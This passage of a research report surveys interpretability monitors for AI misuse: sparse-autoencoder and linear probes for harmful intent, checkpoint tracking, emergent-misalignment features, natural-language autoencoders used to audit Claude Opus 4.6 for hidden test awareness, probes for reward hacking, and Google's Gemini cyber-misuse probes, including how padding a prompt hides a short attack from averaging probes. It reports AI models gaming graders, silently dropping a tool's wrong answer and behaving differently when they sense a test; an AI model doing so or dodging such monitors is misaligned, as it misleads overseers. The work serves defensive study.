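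They also made both sets harder. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals, and the test used different jailbreaks from training. Other prompts kept the wording of the original request but asked for something harmless, such as how many words it contained.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts similar to the training data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

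The SAE itself seems to have been part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations the SAE had rebuilt, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than with the original activations, because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. Further training of the SAE on chatbot conversations reduced this drop to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between feature probes and plain ones.

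*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made a broader comparison across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B using five standard methods, picked the method that did best on a validation set, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. Picking the method on validation data avoids the bias of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test.

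The practitioner chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tested features where they expected them to help, with very few training examples, few examples of one class, or wrong labels, but found no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it was in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than plain ones.

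OpenAI researchers got a more favourable result. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, worked with a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features. Their tasks included finding harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, and telling right from wrong in the model's own answers to factual questions. They compared four methods:

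- a plain linear probe on the last token
- a probe on SAE features, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the passage
- a "prompted" probe, for which they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and read the activation at the end
- the model's own yes-or-no answer to that question

With enough training data, the SAE probe generally beat the plain probe and roughly matched the prompted probe. The prompted probe did best with few examples. However, it requires extra computation for every passage, while the other probes reuse activations the model has already produced. All the probes were much better than the model's own answer at detecting false factual claims.

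Features helped less reliably on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, then trained probes on conversations and tested them on other kinds of text. In two of four comparisons, the SAE probe transferred worse than a plain probe with the same score on familiar data. The prompted probe matched or beat the plain one in all four.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined whether a model's activations show that a question can be answered from a given text. The table lists its results alongside the others.

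| Study | What the probes had to detect | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Plain probe 1.0 AUROC; 20 features about as good, one feature much worse | Plain probe about 0.999; feature probes worse |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied labels | Adding features slightly lowered the average score | Plain probes usually better on 8 tasks |
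| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence, false answers, sentiment | Features generally better with enough training data | Features worse in 2 of 4 comparisons |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) | Whether a question is answerable | Plain probes about 0.9 accuracy; best features about 0.8 | Mixed; a few features matched the plain probe on one dataset |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the probes handled long text. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe used the whole passage, while their plain probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE features seemed to help when a probe could use many tokens, but simple methods without an SAE then achieved similar results. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in which an SAE looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the team tried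 hard to find a good alternative.

The plain probe is therefore the better starting point for a concept that a developer can already name and illustrate. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research after these and similar results. But a detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If 0.1% of harmless requests score higher than every phishing request and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.999. If one request in 10,000 is for phishing, any threshold that catches phishing then raises about ten false alarms for each real case.

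### Finding what nobody has labelled

A probe can detect only the concepts its training examples cover. SAEs need no such examples, so their defenders argue that comparing the two methods on known concepts doesn't test this advantage.

In one example, Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model answered that it had. Just before this answer, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. They doubt they would have thought of this concept in advance, so they would probably have had no reason to build a probe for it.

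Features can also take less work to use once the SAE exists. In seven cases where steering with a feature worked, Templeton and colleagues tried to get the same effect from one or two examples by subtracting the activations for a contrasting text from those for a text about the concept. This worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. They acknowledge that a developer with plenty of examples might do as well or better without an SAE.

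The DeepMind team also found SAEs useful for exploration. In an early version of their data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before the final comparison. They point out that this probably helped the plain probes, which might otherwise have learned the same false cue without anyone noticing. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such cues without an SAE, by running a plain probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

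Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team framed its result. He thought even a perfect SAE might not make probes generalise better, because an automatic method that picks a few features does not use anyone's understanding of them. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and remove the irrelevant features. He and his colleagues had earlier done this to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task.

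In the discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still mattered. If features perform far worse than a plain probe at detecting harmful intent, either the SAE has failed to find the concept or the model has no such concept. He agreed that SAEs had so far been most useful for discovery and for suggesting hypotheses.

Developers know what a phishing email looks like and can generate thousands of examples, which favours using a probe. They know much less about what an agent's activations look like when it combines research, writing and server administration into a phishing campaign. An SAE might help them find what to look for there, if its dictionary contains the relevant features. Once they identify a useful signal, they could collect examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

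### Wording or cause?

The question-mark feature raises a doubt about what any probe detects. A high score shows that something in the activations correlates with the label in the test data. That could be the model's representation of what the user wants, or just a word common in harmful requests.

The DeepMind test offers some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. A detector of dangerous words would flag a prompt that quotes a request for a bomb recipe and asks how many words it contains. Smith and colleagues included such prompts in training, along with lists in which the model was told to ignore the harmful item. The unfamiliar set used different tasks, such as repeating the request in capitals or listing synonyms for its key words. With an overall AUROC of about 0.999, the plain probe cannot have failed on many of these prompts unless they were a tiny part of the test.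 It seems to respond to what the prompt asks for and not just to its vocabulary.

The label still describes the prompt, because the researchers marked a request as harmful whether or not a jailbreak succeeded. A good probe should therefore give the same warning whether the model refuses or complies. This is useful to a developer who wants to detect harmful user intent, but it doesn't identify which part of the model produces the harmful answer. Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe that the features that line up best with a probe can have little influence on the model's answer.

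There is a good argument for preferring signals that influence the model's answer. If every phishing request in a training set mentions a password, a probe may learn to respond to mentions of passwords and will then miss a campaign built on fake invoices. If the model uses some internal variable to decide whether to write a deceptive email, that variable should be active in both cases. A probe that reads the variable should then predict the model's behaviour even on inputs unlike the probe's training data.

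The comparisons between SAEs and plain probes offer only indirect evidence for this, because features were chosen by how well they separated the labels and not by ablation. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest when they asked why SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, so the irrelevant features had hurt the probes somewhat. For the remaining task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. Relevance to a human reader is also different from influence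 on the model, and these results don't guarantee that a feature with one has the other.

A commenter in the discussion with Marks suggested that testing whether features can predict a refusal before the model has finished reading the prompt would be more informative than testing whether they predict human labels of "harmful intent". The model may have its own concept that overlaps with the human one but does not quite match it. An SAE that had found the model's concept would do worse in a comparison based on human labels, even if its feature better predicted what the model would do.

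The same approach would work for phishing. Researchers could choose one set of features by how much ablating them changes the model's emails, and another by how well they separate phishing requests from honest ones. They could then test which set better predicts whether the model will write the email when the request uses an unfamiliar pretext or language. The argument for causal features depends on the model writing all such emails in roughly the same way. If it uses different features for a fake invoice and a fake password reset, features that caused the behaviour in training could fail on new requests too.

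## Noticing a capability while a model is being trained

Templeton and colleagues found the scam-email feature in a finished model that Anthropic was already selling. A developer would prefer to find signs of a phishing skill while there is still time to change the training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can examine the activations of each one. This is most useful if the internals change before the test results do, or if the internals reveal something nobody thought to test.

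### A network that learned to add

The clearest example of a skill developing unseen comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

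The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised its examples. Thousands more epochs (passes through the training data) brought no visible improvement. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into angles and then adds the angles. For a whole number k, let w(k) = 2πk/113. The network represents a as cos(w(k)a) and sin(w(k)a), does the same for b, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

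cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Here x stands for w(k)a and y for w(k)b, so the result is the cosine of the angle that belongs to a + b. A similar rule gives its sine. The network then scores each candidate answer c approximately as

score(c) = sum over k of α(k) × cos(w(k)(a + b − c)),

where α(k) is a weight. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The finished network used five values of k, which the researchers called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would get a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right one. Adding five waves that agree only at the right answer makes the gap much larger.

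The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the key frequencies from its scores, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. So the mechanism was readable, it caused the behaviour, and disabling it removed the skill. The experiment could not test whether this would damage other skills, because the network had no others.

The researchers then applied two progress measures to earlier checkpoints. Both use the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability.

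- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores keep only a constant and the parts that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as the mechanism becomes able to do the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the scores lose only those key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism in place of memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
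|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on test pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the mechanism grew while the ordinary curves stayed flat. Training also penalised large weights, and adding by angles needs smaller weights than memorising the answers. Once the mechanism worked well, this penalty removed the memorised answers, and test performance jumped. Late in the middle phase, someone could have tested the network on every unfamiliar pair and wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing general about addition.

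The progress measures worked because the researchers already knew the mechanism. They found the five frequencies in the finished network, so they could not have calculated either measure halfway through the same run. Barez and colleagues say researchers usually build progress measures this way, by analysing the finished mechanism and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with one task.

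A developer could try to reuse a measure from one model on the next, but it would work only if both models learned the same mechanism. No mechanism for phishing is known yet.

### Features across checkpoints

For language models, researchers have mostly tracked features and not complete mechanisms. They could train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint, but would then have to work out which features in the different dictionaries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is a kind of SAE that takes activations from several checkpoints at once and calculates one shared set of feature strengths. Each checkpoint t has its own decoder:

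x̂(t) = b(t) + f(1)d(1,t) + f(2)d(2,t) + … + f(F)d(F,t)

Here x̂(t) is the rebuilt activation at checkpoint t, f(i) is the strength of feature i, shared across checkpoints, and d(i,t) is that feature's direction at checkpoint t. As in an ordinary SAE, a penalty discourages strong features with long directions. Training therefore shrinks d(i,t) almost to zero at checkpoints where feature i does not help rebuild the activation, so the length of d(i,t) shows roughly how developed the feature is at each checkpoint.

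Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* to 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes of 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To check that length was a fair measure, they trained linear probes to detect the same features at each checkpoint. The probes tended to make smaller errors where the directions were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

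Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often individual tokens and pairs of tokens occur. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

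Around step 1,000, most features also turned almost at right angles to their old directions, then rotated slowly. A probe trained before this point would probably be useless soon afterwards, and one trained later would still need regular checks.

A feature can be present without affecting the answer, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also estimated how much the correct answer depended on each feature at each checkpoint. They then calculated

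share of feature i at checkpoint t = |effect of i at t| ÷ sum of |effect of i| over all the checkpoints compared.

A share near 1 means the feature matters at only one of the checkpoints. The researchers studied three open models with about a billion parameters each, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. It then stayed level until the end, at 286 billion tokens.

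The features continued to change after accuracy levelled off. Early on, the model relied on features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later it relied more on features for grammatical classes, and one feature for prepositions had a share of 0.99 at the final checkpoint. The way a model does a task can therefore change while its test score stays steady, which is a good reason to check again where a skill is located as training continues. But the change in this case was not an early warning, because it continued long after the score had settled.

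Neither crosscoder study was designed to forecast a skill. A crosscoder can't be trained until all the checkpoints it compares exist, and Bayazit and colleagues chose theirs by looking for points where accuracy or activations had shifted. The tasks were also far simpler than planning a phishing campaign. Ge and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement, repeated sequences, and identifying which of two named people a sentence refers to.

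*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compares training checkpoints and models of different sizes, and reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which particular concepts appear. If such thresholds held across a model family, a developer could use the smaller models to estimate when a concept should appear in a larger one, and look for it around then. But finding a concept of fraud in a model would not show that the model could commit fraud.

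### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. They can then compare just two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment: models fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as fantasies about world domination. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then traced the effect in GPT-4o to a small number of "misaligned persona" features, which correspond to traits such as toxicity and sarcasm.

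*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates the OpenAI result on two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the original models, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. They ran the old and new versions on the same prompts and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. If Δ is the new average minus the old one, then each feature gets the score

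score of feature i = (Δ · d(i)) ÷ (‖Δ‖ × ‖d(i)‖).

A score of 1 would mean that the whole change was in the direction of feature i. The highest scores in Llama were only about 0.13, so no single feature accounts for the change. The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features. They used another language model to suggest labels, and steered each feature to see whether doing so made the fine-tuned behaviour more likely on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash.

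The ten Llama features the researchers present include one for an "evil" role that users ask chatbots to play, one for psychological manipulation, and one for scams, fraud and phishing attempts. When they set the ten chosen features in each model to zero, the share of misaligned answers fell considerably and the answers stayed coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

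These features concern a propensity rather than a capability. Fine-tuning made the models more inclined to give harmful answers, but the rise in the scam feature does not show that Llama became better at writing scams. A rise is also an unreliable sign of harmful training, because Llama's chosen features rose surprisingly far when the researchers fine-tuned it on good data, though less than with the bad advice. A developer who used such features as an alarm would need to know how much they rise after harmless fine-tuning.

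The method would also have trouble with a completely new skill. The SAE learned its dictionary from the original model, so it can describe the change only in terms of concepts that model already had. A crosscoder trained on both versions could find features that exist only in the new one, but someone would still have to notice that one of those features mattered.

### Harms that nobody has listed

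Probes depend on labelled examples, and there are none for a harm that nobody has foreseen. Even a hundred excellent probes for known problems might therefore not detect a new one.

Broad probes partly avoid this problem. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, which needed no examples of the hidden behaviour, worked across several base models and triggers. But such a probe probably depends on the model representing its behaviour as dangerous. A phishing agent that researches an official and writes to them about a conference may have activations much like those of an agent doing ordinary office work.

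Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that does not need a list of harms. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description. It consists of two language models that train together:

- The verbaliser receives one activation from the model under study and writes a description of it.
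- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, and r(z) is the activation the reconstructor builds from z. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor will usually do worse. Training therefore favours descriptions that contain more of the information in the activation, whatever that information is about.

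Both parts started as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor kept only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text that produced each activation, and trained both parts on the summaries. After this training the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%.

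The descriptions can achieve a low loss without being true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code that stored information in word order or punctuation. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

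### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One case involved early training checkpoints that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, Russian appeared in the NLA descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

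The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. The researchers guessed that faulty training data had caused this, and then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is unusually good confirmation because the evidence from the training data does not depend on the NLA being right.

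In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how features influence an answer, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive.

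The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they counted 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

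Nobody can directly check what a model represents about its situation, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that representation. They steered the model towards or away from activations associated with being tested, and the count rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The count fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

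In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions showed fewer signs of test awareness than the model's written reasoning. The randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the short passage in which the model discussed being tested, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. Descriptions that show no sign of danger are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

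The descriptions made false claims about the text the model had read. The rate was substantial, and longer training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they would have no equivalent record for checking a claim that a model is planning something.

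The researchers found some evidence that the descriptions reflect what causes the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction, and applied it to the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

Researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known errors in how a grading system scored its answers. An AI agent equipped with NLAs could find this motive without access to the training data, a result they had not reliably seen with earlier tools. But the output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned only some of the odd behaviours, not the motive behind them.

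NLAs are the most promising of these methods for unforeseen harms, but they have not yet given warning of an unsuspected capability. In the language and calculator cases, researchers noticed odd behaviour first, and the descriptions then helped explain it. In the test-awareness work, the researchers already knew what to look for. To catch a new phishing skill, someone would have to choose the right conversations, produce descriptions at the right layer, and recognise the important sentence among many harmless or false ones.

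### Monitoring for reward hacking

When developers know which harm they want to detect, they can use a method that needs much less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model might copy an answer key or exploit a bug in the program that grades it. This is a particular problem during training because the high score reinforces the cheating.

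Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, first measured how common reward hacking was in three leading open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Across three common agent benchmarks, it counted reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and reproducing a memorised solution when the instructions called for an original one. These are less serious than stealing an answer key, so the figures do not mean that most attempts involved serious cheating.

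The researchers used simple, artificial programming examples to find an internal signal. They subtracted the average activation for one kind of example from the average for another, which gave them a direction. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated this direction strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that used an almost invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the programming examples, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than a coding habit.

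Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that another language model misses when reading the written reasoning, and that they work well on data not used to build them. The title's claim that models "know" they are cheating goes further than this evidence. A direction that is active both when a model cheats and on text about cheating could help the model choose to cheat, or it could only reflect what the model is doing. It would take a causal test to tell which.

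Probes are attractive mainly because they could run throughout training, when agents produce far too much text for people to read. Goodfire proposes pausing a run when the probes detect cheating, and using them to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage it. Developers could then repair those tasks before training continues. The company is still studying how well these measures reduce reward hacking. Rewarding a model directly for keeping a monitor's score low can make the monitor unreliable, because the model may continue the behaviour in a form the monitor no longer detects.

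EleutherAI, a research group, has tried to predict which kinds of cheating will appear later in training, rather than detect them as they happen. Its method doesn't use activations. It starts the model off with passages of reasoning that tend to lead to cheating, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write those passages itself. Early in training, its estimates were far below the true rates, sometimes by several powers of ten, but their trend perfectly separated the types of cheating that later emerged from those that did not. EleutherAI warns that its setting may be easier than real training and that the method still needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs. Even so, developers should compare any internal warning sign with behavioural forecasts like these as well as with ordinary tests.

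### Following phishing through training

None of these studies tracked phishing or any other cyber skill across training checkpoints. The closest result is the scam feature in Llama, which comes from a single comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning on medical advice.

In a useful study, researchers would choose the internal measure using an earlier model, then apply it unchanged to a new training run. At each checkpoint, they would also test the model's phishing ability as hard as they could, including with some fine-tuning, because a weak test would detect the ability late and make any internal signal look early. They would also need to track the signal on honest persuasive emails, such as charity appeals, because an equal rise there would show only that the model was becoming a better writer.

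Such a study might work for writing deceptive emails. It would be harder for a complete campaign, because each of the ordinary skills involved could improve gradually and for legitimate reasons, without a separate phishing mechanism ever appearing. Some of the capability may also be added after training, as GTG-20006's instruction files and mailing software were. A developer who examined every checkpoint could still have missed that part of the campaign.

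## Google's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google uses probes to monitor requests to its Gemini models for cyber misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs tested, the data and the error rates, which makes this the most fully documented case of such probes in a public product. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed, but the paper does not specify their exact design or report how they perform on live traffic.

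Google's researchers wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber attacks. They give no separate result for phishing, but they faced the same dual-use problem, because requests for help with attacks resemble questions about defence and even everyday programming.

A second language model could check every request for misuse that the first fails to refuse, but this might double the cost of the service if the second model were as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already calculates. The researchers estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each prompt.

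### From many tokens to one score

The probes work directly on activations from the layer halfway through the model, without a sparse autoencoder. Each probe has to turn the activations from all of a prompt's tokens into a single score, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million.

The simplest design is the mean linear probe:

score = (w·x(1) + w·x(2) + … + w·x(n)) ÷ n

Here x(j) is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns in training. The probe counts every token equally.

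An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list y(j). From this list it calculates two numbers:

a(j) = exp(q·y(j))

s(j) = v·y(j)

The value s(j) describes how suspicious the token looks, and a(j) is the weight it gets. The probe learns both q and v. Its score is the weighted average

score = (a(1)s(1) + … + a(n)s(n)) ÷ (a(1) + … + a(n)).

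The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes the same kind of average, but only over ten neighbouring tokens at a time. For the window that ends at token t, it calculates

r(t) = (a(t−9)s(t−9) + … + a(t)s(t)) ÷ (a(t−9) + … + a(t)).

The rolling-window probe then slides the window along the prompt and keeps the largest r(t) as the score. The attention and rolling-window probes both compute scores with ten different pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up the results. Finally, each probe adds a constant, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number is above a threshold.

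### How a long prompt hides a short request

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so someone could ask for malware in a few words and surround the request with entire libraries of harmless code. As an invented example, suppose the request is 30 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and a probe flags any prompt with a score above 0.

Suppose a harmful request has 30 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. If the whole prompt is 100 tokens long, the mean linear probe gives it a score of (30 × 10 − 70) ÷ 100 = 2.3 and flags it. If the prompt is 900,000 tokens long, the score is (300 − 899,970) ÷ 900,000, or about −0.9996. A prompt with no harmful request would score −1. Lowering the threshold enough to separate the two would not work in practice, because the scores of ordinary prompts differ by much more than 0.0004.

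Attention helps only if the harmful tokens get very large weights. If each gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 98% of the total weight in the short prompt, and the score is about 9.8. In the long prompt, the request has only 0.5% of the weight, and the score is about −0.95. For the long prompt to reach the threshold, each harmful token would need about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Training on short prompts does little to produce such large weights, because 150 times is already more than enough for those prompts.

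Prompt length has little effect on the rolling-window probe's score. At least one ten-token window lies entirely inside the request, so the score is 10 in both cases.

Taking the largest value makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more windows. If each window in a harmless prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, and the windows were independent, a prompt with 900,000 windows would set off the alarm 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this risk, since a single odd token rarely raises the whole window's score. Kramár and colleagues also tested MultiMax probes, in which each head takes the value of its highest-scoring token. One such probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and another, with 20 heads, flagged 82%.

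### The data and the threshold

The researchers trained the probes on just 3,175 examples. They kept some kinds of prompt out of training to test how well the probes worked under distribution shift.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
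| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack | no | no | yes |
| Disguised attacks (two sets) | no | no | yes |

Even where the training, validation and test sets include the same kinds of data, the examples differ. The ordinary traffic used for training came from one Google product, while that used for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts were about coding, but all of the test prompts were. Security experts wrote or selected the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

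The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the others, the researchers put the attack at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They left 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks out of the clean test because those attacks reused requests from the training data. The remaining prompts are still artificial, and an attacker might hide a request more cleverly.

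A threshold involves a judgement about which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Their published test errors fit the formula

weighted error = (50 × ordinary + 5 × missed + 2 × security) ÷ 57,

where each term is the average error rate over the test sets of that kind. For the selected probe, the averages are about 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which gives 2.6%. With these weights, it is worth missing up to ten more attacks in every hundred to avoid flagging one more ordinary prompt in every hundred. The researchers chose such a high weight for ordinary prompts because real attacks are very rare. They consider an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable. There were no such questions in the data used to set the threshold, so the weight of 2 affected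 only the reported test error.

An earlier version of the formula gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the selected design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts and 2.0% of the short security questions, but missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as with the final weights. Kramár and colleagues thought such miss rates were too high and changed the weight once.

### What the probes caught and missed

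The table gives the main results and includes ordinary Gemini models used as monitors for comparison. The "moving average" probe is a linear probe that keeps a running average of token scores, with each new token counting for half. Its final score is the highest value that average reaches.

| Monitor | Flagged: ordinary short | Flagged: ordinary long | Flagged: short security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: attacks over a conversation | Weighted error |
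|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Moving average probe | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
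| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The probes' miss rates differed by only a few percentage points on short attacks. On long attacks, the mean linear probe missed nearly everything and the attention probe missed seven in eight, while the selected probe, which uses a rolling window, missed about one in 33. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen little reason to prefer the rolling window.

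The attention probe could also handle long prompts when it was trained on them. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long prompts do not fit into the memory of the machines that train the probe. The rolling window provided most of the benefit with training on short examples alone.

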